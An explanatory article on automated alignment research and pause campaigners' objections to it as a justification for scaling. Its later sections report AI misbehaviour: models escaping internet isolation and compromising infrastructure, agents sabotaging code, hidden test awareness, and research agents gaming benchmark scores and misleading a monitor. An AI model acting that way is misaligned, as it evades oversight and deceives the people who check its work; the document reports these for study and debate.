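# Pause advocates on automated alignment as a justification for continued AI scaling

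## What the AI companies proposed and who wants a pause

Automated alignment is the proposal that AI systems should do much of the research needed to make more powerful AI systems safe. Some people call it alignment bootstrapping, or having AI do the alignment homework. OpenAI set out the proposal in 2022 and built a research team around it in 2023, and other leading developers have since made similar promises. Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that these promises give companies a reason to keep building when they should stop.

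Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it its abilities, and then train it further towards the behaviour they want. In 2022, OpenAI mainly did this further training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to a model a hundred times larger without the extra training. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into the original GPT-3 model, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. InstructGPT was still sometimes untruthful and sometimes failed to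 follow simple instructions.

A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at a given time. Models lose the label quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the most capable models.

Scaling means training ever more capable models, chiefly with more computing power ("compute") and better methods. It has worked well enough that companies spend most of their money on it. It doesn't require anyone to understand in detail how a new ability arises inside the model, so capability can advance faster than alignment.

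### How AI would do the alignment research

The plan starts from a weakness in human feedback. People can judge whether a short answer is polite or correct, but they struggle to find every flaw in a large body of code or a scientific paper. OpenAI also warned in 2022 that models might learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so the company's existing techniques would not carry over to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

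One partial remedy is to give evaluators AI help. OpenAI had trained a model to summarise individual chapters so that people who had not read a book could judge a summary of it. Another model wrote criticisms of summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms helped even when OpenAI had asked people to write summaries that looked plausible but were wrong.

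With assisted evaluation, humans still have to invent the alignment techniques. OpenAI thought a method that keeps working at any level of capability was probably very hard to find, and chose what it called the more pragmatic aim of building and aligning a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. The 2022 statement and the 2023 announcement together describe this plan.

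The company first trains an AI alignment researcher, which needs only roughly human-level ability, and only in the relevant fields. OpenAI expected such a "narrower" system to be easier to align than a general one. It also thought language models suited the job because they learn a great deal about human values from their training text, did not in 2022 act as independent agents with their own goals, and can do much of the work by writing or coding, without unrestricted internet access.

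OpenAI next planned to check the automated researcher before relying on it. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings (interpretability). It would then test these methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them.

Once the automated researcher passes, the company runs it at scale, with what the announcement called "vast amounts of compute". Human researchers move from producing alignment work to reviewing it. This step depends on OpenAI's explicit claim that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, particularly with AI assistance. OpenAI's stated goal was to hand almost all of the intellectual labour to AI.

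The automated researchers then help align their more capable successors, which can in turn help align the next generation. Humans remain involved throughout, but the machines do a growing share of the work. OpenAI described the end of the process as iteratively aligning superintelligence.

Proponents want to automate alignment research because human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up. A person needs years of training to become useful in the field, while a company with one competent automated researcher can run as many copies as its hardware allows, in parallel and around the clock. Proponents reason that if AI capabilities are accelerating, alignment research has to accelerate by the same means or fall behind. OpenAI's 2022 statement cited speed and quality as the advantages and did not mention a shortage of people. The 2023 announcement came closer to doing so, since it was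 also a recruitment notice and urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch fields.

In 2022, OpenAI also listed the plan's limitations. Using AI to help evaluate AI could amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the AI assistant. The problems of aligning very advanced systems might differ from those of aligning current ones, in which case lessons from models like InstructGPT would be of little direct use. And even the least capable model that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous if not properly aligned. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we won't get much help from our own systems".

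### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to pursue this approach. Its leaders would be Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, who had co-written the 2022 statement. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

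The company said it was in a hurry because it believed that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and might lead to the disempowerment or even the extinction of humanity, and it had no method for steering such a system. It aimed at superintelligence rather than artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

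The best-known part of the announcement was OpenAI's pledge to spend 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" over the four years. The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, so it would not grow with later purchases. The new team was the company's main research bet on the problem, but OpenAI expected other teams to contribute and said it would share the results widely, including for the benefit of models built elsewhere.

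In a footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety communities it had been solved. If the team fell short of very high confidence, OpenAI hoped its findings would at least let the company and others "plan appropriately". The announcement set no conditions on OpenAI's training of more capable models in the meantime.

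OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the month Fortune (2024) reported Sutskever's departure, but the idea of automating alignment persisted. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, has made the related argument that useful safety research needs frontier models.

### The campaigners

Joep Meindertsma put his job running a software firm on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months before the Superalignment announcement. The name came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published that March. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

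A pause here means a halt to training more capable general AI, and PauseAI wants governments to enforce it internationally. In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve large training runs and the deployment of models. Developers could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety could be guaranteed. The proposal counted a model as more powerful if it met any one of these tests:

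- it had more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model
- its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations
- its developers expected it to be more capable than GPT-4

Inspectors would verify compliance by tracking specialised chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres, among other means. The rules would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

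The proposed pause could be permanent. PauseAI said that alignment may be unsolvable and that, if so, nobody should ever train such systems. The group also thinks even a controllable superintelligence would need strong democratic control, because it would be too powerful for any one company or country. By December 2025 PauseAI had dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and was asking for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems".

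PauseAI's leaders treat a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would back a better method if one appeared. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, describe the group's public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately anchored in a binding treaty. They accept that a unilateral pause, in which one company stops while its rivals carry on, is no long-term answer, so the campaign focuses on the American and Chinese governments, which matter most. During 2026 Fournes called for Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and for Britain to convene a summit on such a treaty. The French group Pause IA called a march through Paris for 14 November 2026, with a route from the American embassy to the Chinese one, according to Boero (2026), in *Une marche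 pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*.

PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, was founded and is led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. On her Future of Life Institute profile page, *Holly Elmore*, she describes the group's aim as an international treaty to pause frontier AI development until there is "representative oversight" and developers can proceed safely. This stated aim is close to PauseAI's demand. But on its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, the group says it can do good without winning the treaty, and predicts that most of its benefit will come from making more moderate safety measures politically possible.

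The two groups differ more over how to treat the people who build AI. PauseAI once listed PauseAI US among its national organisations, but in 2026 it publicly withdrew its endorsement of the American group's leadership, arguing that campaigners should condemn harmful actions without attacking people's character. Elmore takes a harder line. In a post quoted in the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, she wrote that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them. But she told Goldman that she had expelled the two activists who later founded Stop AI, a group that protests at OpenAI's offices, after they pushed for illegal civil disobedience.

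ControlAI wants a ban on developing superintelligent AI, by anyone, anywhere. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines this as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The group regards many other AI systems as benign. Its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to enforce the ban. ControlAI campaigns by briefing politicians repeatedly. It began in Britain, where it wrote unprompted to every lawmaker. It now reports having briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, and counts over 125 British lawmakers as supporters.

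Da Rui and Fournes see this as a division of labour, with policy groups such as ControlAI making the case to politicians while PauseAI organises the voters who make it safe for those politicians to act. They recall that Saskia Bricmont, a Member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

The two demands would stop OpenAI's plan at different points. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have required a guarantee of safety and an international agency's approval before a company trained a human-level alignment researcher, since any such model would be more capable than GPT-4. ControlAI's ban, read literally, would apply later, to the superintelligent successors that the automated researcher was supposed to align.

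## The argument that a promised solution excuses continued scaling

PauseAI and its allies could have called automated alignment a weak plan and left it there. Many of them think the plan does harm, because it lets a company that cannot yet align superintelligence go on building towards it. Their complaint combines three claims, and campaigners often move from one to another without saying so:

- The licence claim is that companies use the plan to justify training more capable models, which would otherwise look indefensible.
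- The forecast of failure is that the plan will probably not work.
- The objection to the gamble is that nobody may stake humanity's survival on the plan while its chance of success is unknown.

These claims need different evidence. The licence claim is about what companies say and do, and it could be true even of a plan that would work. The forecast of failure is about the technology. The objection to the gamble is a moral position, which someone can hold without any view on how hard alignment is. But the licence claim is only an accusation if one of the others is also true, because a sound plan is a good reason to keep building.

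### The early replies to OpenAI

The complaint predates the Superalignment team. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on alignment for two decades, wrote in TIME that OpenAI openly intended to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework". He thought that hearing this should be enough to alarm people. More broadly, he predicted that if anyone builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, everyone will die.

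Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, responded to the Superalignment announcement that same month with an opinion article in The Information headlined *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. The headline presents a pause as an alternative to the research, whereas OpenAI had announced the research without setting any conditions on further training. Shapira's recommendation doesn't depend on the research failing, since someone who thought it had a fair chance of success could still want OpenAI to wait for the result.

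Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to human survival, wrote a longer case that year with Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder. They objected to relying on alignment in general and did not discuss handing the research to AI. To continue, they wrote, meant "literally betting our lives" on the companies' ability to solve an open scientific problem. They argued that people normally solve hard problems by trial and error, but the first uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again. In the same passage they also predicted that humanity "will not be able to navigate it safely", a claim that needs much more support than their objection to taking the risk.

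In a part of their article that bears on automation, Barten and Meindertsma call human-level AI dangerous because it could do AI research, so each system could build a better one (recursive self-improvement). OpenAI's automated researcher would need a similar skill to be useful, which would raise the same concern unless OpenAI could confine it to alignment work.

One reader thought the article was a reasonable summary of the case for a pause but disliked one of its comparisons. Barten and Meindertsma had likened a conflict with superintelligence to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, whose moves nobody can predict but who will certainly win. The reader pointed out that people know this from Carlsen's past games, and that no such record exists for a war between humans and AI. This point weakens the forecast that AI would win, but it does little to answer the objection to the gamble, because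 the missing record is one reason the odds are unknown.

PauseAI made a short version of the complaint in a flyer. Citing OpenAI's 2022 statement, it wrote that the company's "official plan to prevent human extinction" was to have future AI systems solve alignment. It added that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published no strategy, and concluded that "no one has a serious plan". PauseAI did not argue in the flyer that OpenAI's plan was unserious but, like Yudkowsky, relied on the reader's reaction to it. It also did not accuse OpenAI of using the plan as an excuse.

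Some months after the Superalignment announcement, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* in Scientific American. He listed Superalignment among the efforts that "amount to enabling irresponsible development" because they encourage the belief that someone will find the solutions in time. His argument depends on the strong forecast that alignment has only partial solutions and that a superintelligence would exploit any gap they left.

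Hunt put the point to Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team. Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, that solutions are either "good enough" or not, and that the standard depends on how the technology develops. Hunt then asked what would happen if AI improved itself explosively before anyone had strong solutions. Leike replied, "You already know the answer to this question." He conceded the danger but did not name a point at which OpenAI would stop.

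Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist whose work Hunt relied on, drew a milder conclusion from the same premise. He thought alignment research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which he considered better than nothing. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. Even if Yampolskiy's figures are right, a 2% chance of success does not justify a company's decision to build superintelligence, though doubling the chance from 1% is well worth doing if someone will build it regardless.

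### Dickens's case against bootstrapping

By 2025 the plan to automate alignment research was no longer mainly OpenAI's. The essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* found that it was central to the published plans of DeepMind and Anthropic, and to proposals by individual researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Its author, Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, also wrote the most direct attack on the method, *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (2025). He says there that he could give technical reasons why the method is hard but doesn't need any to know that it is a bad plan.

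He begins by arguing that a company that plans to have AI solve alignment is "admitting defeat" on solving it itself. He concludes that the problem, though of unknown difficulty, is hard enough that the company doesn't expect its own staff to solve it. OpenAI's doubts in 2022 about finding a lasting method support part of this. But the company also gave speed as a reason for automating the work, and people often use machines for work they could eventually do themselves. The safer reading is that the companies don't expect to solve alignment themselves in time. That is still an awkward admission, because these companies help decide how much time there is.

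Dickens also points out that nobody has ever used slightly superhuman AI to do most of the work on a problem like this. OpenAI had tested one part of the process, AI-written criticisms that helped people find flaws in summaries, but not the whole process, in which a system that people can only partly check aligns a more capable successor.

Dickens then applies two rules of thumb, that a problem of unknown difficulty is harder than you think and that an untried technique is less effective than you think. These are sensible corrections for overconfidence, but they can't be used to estimate a probability. Anyone following them would have advised against many first attempts that worked, including the real Moon landing. Alignment differs from those cases because, on his last premise, failure would be catastrophic for everyone. Dickens concludes that you shouldn't create the need to solve such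 a problem when you don't yet have the methods.

He illustrates this with an imaginary NASA that wants to reach the Moon before anyone has invented metalworking. It builds wooden rockets and has no theory of how to make a material that will survive burning fuel, but it reports good progress because in 2020 it had only maple and now it has oak. He is mocking companies that treat better behaviour in today's models as evidence that they will be able to align superintelligence. OpenAI itself warned in 2022 that lessons from current models might not carry over.

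The comparison fails in one respect, because better timber does not help anyone discover metal, whereas a better AI researcher might discover an approach to alignment that people have missed. Defenders of the companies' plan are counting on that possibility. Dickens could answer that engineers would see the wooden rocket burn on the launch pad, while a misaligned AI researcher might produce work that looks sound. The dispute then depends on whether people can reliably check the automated researcher's work, a technical question that his essay does not address.

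Dickens regards one defence as coherent. A company could say that its plan may well kill everyone, but that if it stopped, a rival would build superintelligence with even worse techniques. He still thinks the people who believe this are wrong, but he says he understands them. He objects that, to his knowledge, nobody working directly on superintelligence or its alignment had said this in that capacity. He wants every major safety plan from an AI company to open with a warning that the plan is "frighteningly risky" and exists only because there is no wide agreement about the danger. He also wants the companies to push for global regulation. He argues that when they conceal how hard the problem is, governments see no emergency, coordination becomes harder, and the careful developers then feel forced to follow the dangerous plan.

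This complaint is now partly out of date. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described company executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter about a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. But the statement doesn't bind their employers, and asking for a slower race is milder than the notice Dickens proposed, in which a company would call its own plan unacceptably dangerous.

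### Whether companies use the plan as their justification

Most of these writers assert or assume that companies use the promise of automated alignment to excuse continued scaling. To support this claim, they would need to show companies citing automated alignment when asked why they are still scaling.

Some evidence comes from *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, which describes how safety arguments helped win support for decisions that advanced capabilities. While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, led the push from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and justified it in significant part by saying it would help alignment research. Colleagues later presented WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, as an alignment project, on the theory that looking things up would make it more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the work, and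 WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

The essay draws partly on memory and on what its author understood from others, and the author does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. More importantly, these arguments were about what human researchers needed. They show that "this will help alignment" could win support for more capable models at OpenAI, but not that anyone promised AI would do the alignment research and treated that promise as permission to continue.

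Company leaders also justify scaling in other ways. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI (quoted in Willison 2026). He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". If OpenAI gave up on automated alignment, it could still argue that it needs to scale for defence, or that its rivals would continue anyway. This counts against the strongest version of the licence claim, that scaling would look indefensible without the promise of automated alignment. But the defence Pachocki described requires AI that is both "powerful" and "aligned", so his argument still depends on a plan for alignment, even though he did not offer that plan as his reason for scaling.

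Automated alignment is also an unusually convenient justification for a company that wants to keep scaling, because the company can count each increase in capability as a contribution to safety. If a model doubles the pace of alignment research, its developer can argue that a larger one would do even better, and can repeat the argument once it has built that one. Under OpenAI's plan, a roughly human-level automated researcher would be good enough, but the company never committed to stop scaling at that level while the researcher worked.

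In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* Dickens worries that companies may not spend their resources on alignment research even once AI can do it. If he is right, they would have justified scaling by promising research they never delivered. Observers can test this prediction against the companies' budgets and priorities.

### Whether alignment researchers should quit

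In 2026 the head of PauseAI extended the charge from the companies' plans to the people doing the research. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* calls empirical alignment research (experiments on actual models) "a complete failure as a field". According to the essay, this research has accelerated capabilities, sustained a delusion that anyone is close to aligning these systems, and provided safety-washing, the use of safety work to make a dangerous activity look responsible. It tells everyone in the field to quit immediately and asks funders to move their money to policy, treaty and advocacy work.

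The essay's main evidence is a security incident in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The PauseAI writer is angriest that OpenAI went on training more powerful systems and kept its plan to automate AI research. But OpenAI did delay frontier training runs after the incident, and in August Albergotti's *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026) described the company as slowing its frontier work because of safety concerns.

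Although the incident is good evidence that OpenAI could not reliably control its models, it gives little reason to close the field of alignment research. OpenAI worked out why the models had behaved as they did by reviewing their written reasoning with monitoring techniques, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the alignment failures. This work was empirical alignment research, and if everyone in the field had already quit, PauseAI would know much less about the event its essay depends on.

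Some of PauseAI's own volunteers value this work. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an essay by da Rui and Fournes, one volunteer told a technical researcher that the group's meetings with politicians "could not work" without such research to point to. Fournes also made a more modest request in a separate post, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation drew wide attention to AI risk. He asked people who work in AI safety to drop everything and work on policy and the media, and spoke of days rather than weeks or months. Someone could agree to that and still think the research is worthwhile.

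PauseAI US officially takes a softer line than *Into the endgame*. The organisers' talking points at PauseCon 2026, its conference in Washington, included "We cautiously support some technical safety work" and a refusal to work with the AI companies, for fear that the industry would capture the people involved. But Elmore wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she expects meaningful technical safety work only after a pause.

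The discussion under *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* shows how far pause supporters differ. The author, who works at MIRI and came away impressed by the conference, supports many forms of alignment research. The author expects most of them to fail but thinks they are worth trying, and says that much of the work on reading models' internal workings seems to advance capabilities very little. The author opposes attempts to automate AI research itself, writing "The faster you build it, the sooner you die," because the likely gain in capabilities outweighs any gain in alignment. This objection applies to the central step of OpenAI's plan.

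One critic in the same discussion thought even cautious support was far too grudging. The critic argued that only an international agreement could prevent human-level AI and that researchers who leave the field do nothing to bring about such an agreement, so the world badly needs them to work on alignment in the meantime.

A participant in another 2026 discussion, *Should safety researchers quit frontier labs*, explained how safety-washing could work, arguing that alignment researchers at the companies have often hidden a model's faults instead of removing them. The participant claimed that if they had refused to patch the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, customers would have seen the underlying problem and commercial progress would have halted. Someone replied that the companies would have found less responsible people to do the patching, which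 seems likely given the money at stake. A member of OpenAI's alignment team, who admitted to being biased, distrusted any argument for making things worse now so that they might turn out better later.

Others in that discussion judged particular kinds of work instead of the whole field. They rated keeping secure records of what models do and giving outside assessors access above training that merely improves a model's visible behaviour. This is a more useful test than the one in *Into the endgame*, because outside assessors can embarrass a company, while improving a chatbot's behaviour mostly helps sell the product.

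### Whether unknown odds are enough to forbid the gamble

The forecast that automated alignment will fail is uncertain. None of these writers derives a probability for it, and Dickens explicitly declines to argue from the technical details. The objection to the gamble can hold without a forecast, because it applies even if disaster is unlikely. Barten and Meindertsma quote Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, who said he had met nobody at an AI laboratory who put the risk of a next-generation model "blowing up the planet" below 1%. Few people would let a private company take even a 1% chance with everyone's lives without the public's consent. Developers have since trained several generations of models without destroying the planet, but that outcome would be likely even if each generation had carried a 1% risk.

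Meindertsma gave the objection a firmer basis in an April 2024 interview for Clearer Thinking, *Should we pause AI development*. He said that governments can lift a pause but nobody can undo the creation of superhuman intelligence. This is a reason to wait when the odds are unknown and researchers might learn more in the meantime. He conceded that his condition for restarting was vague. PauseAI wanted "provably safe" AI, but he didn't know how to build such a system or exactly how to define one, and was not convinced that anyone could. A pause on those terms might never end, and humanity would then lose whatever benefits advanced AI could have brought.

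The objection is weaker against a single company, because of the defence that Dickens finds coherent. As an illustration, the chance of catastrophe might be 20% if a careful company continues, 25% if it stops while its rivals continue, and 5% if governments halt everyone by treaty. The company could then defend continuing, but everyone, including the company, should still want the treaty. Without good estimates, the company can't be sure that its participation lowers the risk. It may reasonably believe that it is more careful than its rivals, but competing with them also adds to the race.

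How far the campaigners can rely on a treaty depends on how likely one is. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, said that their gut feeling had started at about 15% and that recent events had raised it, but nowhere near 50%. So the campaigners are working with unknown odds too. Their gamble is far easier to defend, since a failed campaign leaves the world roughly where it was. The low odds are also no reason for a company to keep quiet, because it can ask governments for a binding halt while it continues to compete.

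## Whether safety research needs the newest models

Anthropic has given a reason for building frontier models that doesn't depend on AI doing the alignment research. In March 2023, four months before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, Anthropic, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), argued that useful safety research needs frontier models, and that this takes an organisation which both works with large models and puts safety first. It gave four reasons:

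- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge, and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself to follow written principles.
- Researchers need to learn how safety methods change as models grow.
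- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic admitted that safety-motivated research might speed up dangerous technology. It also worried that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. If alignment proved essentially unsolvable, the company said, its role would be to gather the evidence and warn the world so that it could prevent the development of dangerous AI. But it cautioned that a hopeless situation might look like a good one until very powerful AI existed. Anthropic might therefore find the evidence that it should stop only after building a model that it should not have built.

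Researchers might need frontier models to study them or to have them do the research. Anthropic's four reasons are about studying the models, while the companies' plans for automated alignment depend on the models doing the research.

### Frontier models as something to study

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued similarly against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thought some earlier alignment work had spread misleading ideas, such as that AI systems would rigidly maximise a goal. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which progress would stall and plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because no evidence could refute it.

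Events since then partly support her. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as autonomous agents. If governments had halted training at GPT-4, researchers would have had much less of this behaviour to examine.

But researchers could keep experimenting with existing models during a pause, and would have more time to do it. Anthropic's fear of falling behind is a good argument against a unilateral pause but a weak one against the international pause that PauseAI wants, because that would stop everyone from advancing the frontier.

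Anthropic's first reason still applies under an international pause, since nobody can observe a problem that appears only in a system more capable than any yet built. But this will be true of every future model too, so a company deciding whether to build the next one has to compare what it would learn with the danger of building it. Anthropic accepted the need for this comparison for one kind of experiment in 2023, when it said it would not deliberately train dangerous tendencies into models capable of serious harm.

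Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, includes the objection that gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in relatively simple systems, and that a pause might only replace it with a sudden jump later. A treaty that let developers resume in small, inspected steps would avoid the jump, but it would be harder to negotiate than an agreement to stop.

Outside researchers could do some of this work without building anything, but they would need more access than customers get. Anthropic said in a footnote that API access, which lets paying developers send requests to a model, is not enough for research on a model's internal workings or on how further training changes it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites figures for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. In about 1% of transcripts, the model's output mentioned that it might be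 in a test, while probes of its internal workings found signs of such awareness in 29%. Researchers who could read only the output would have missed most of these cases.

This is a strong argument for deep access to existing models, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to train a stronger one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine its internals, and one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought researchers outside the companies were now mostly better placed than those inside. Companies can also give outsiders access to closed models. Lynch did the 2026 study through Anthropic's fellowship programme, with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from MATS, a research training programme. Such arrangements depend on the company's goodwill, although a government that could enforce a pause could presumably also require companies to give independent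 researchers access. With that access, researchers could do most research on existing models without building new ones, but they couldn't study how a more capable model turns out.

### Elmore on technical research and company jobs

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US objects to safety research depending on AI companies. In an early 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, she disputed the advice that people worried about AI should take jobs at the companies, and said she saw "no meaningful path to impact on safety" in working there as a researcher. She thought staff would absorb their employer's values and that non-disclosure agreements would keep them quiet. She also wrote that the effective altruism movement shielded Anthropic from scrutiny because so many people from the movement already worked there.

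Elmore also argued that "the emphasis on technical solutions only benefits" the companies, and that it "just so happens" that anyone who wants to work on the big models has to work with them. Another participant replied that this begged the question, because the emphasis benefits only the companies if technical research fails to make models safe, which was the point in dispute. The participant added that a company's incentive to say something is a reason to distrust the company, but not evidence that the statement is false. Elmore then clarified that she did not think technical safety work was worthless, but that the companies gain when people emphasise it to the exclusion of everything else.

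The clarified claim is much easier to defend. It gives outsiders a reason to discount Anthropic's assurance that safety research needs frontier models, but they can't use the claim to determine whether the assurance is true.

Her view of company jobs came partly from her earlier work on wild animal welfare. She had looked into placing sympathetic people in American government agencies and, after some interviews and historical research, decided it was a bad idea. She had no data on AI companies, but predicted that, "generously", one in ten safety-minded researchers who joined one would keep their purpose and have an effect. Someone who also had no such data replied that many people who took well-paid jobs to give money away had kept their values, probably far more than a tenth, but conceded that this was an impression and that an AI company's aims might conflict more directly with safety.

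Others wanted at least a few concerned people inside who could blow the whistle. Elmore agreed that this would be "super useful", but asked how an employee's private knowledge would ever reach the public.

She identified the central disagreement as how much researchers already know. One participant feared that humanity might fail even though all the necessary insights existed, with those insights still undeveloped. Elmore put the probability "as low as 5%" that existing insights could protect people from superintelligence and be ready in time without a slowdown or a halt. She was not estimating the probability that alignment is solvable. The figure fits her view that meaningful technical safety work will come only after a pause, but she did not show how she reached it.

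### Frontier models as research workers

The best test so far of AI as an alignment researcher comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

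For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents running on Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's code. They were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

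Chen and colleagues measured the share of the remaining gap that a method closed on each benchmark:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted when another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations.

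For comparison, 28 safety researchers averaging two and a half years' experience had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

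The comparison with humans overstates the agents' advantage. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

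The repairs may also have harmed the models' performance more than Anthropic suggests in its summary, where it writes that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities". Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in an appendix to the blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the capabilities check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

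Some agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

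In an experiment closer to what the companies propose, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Within about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and found one that closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

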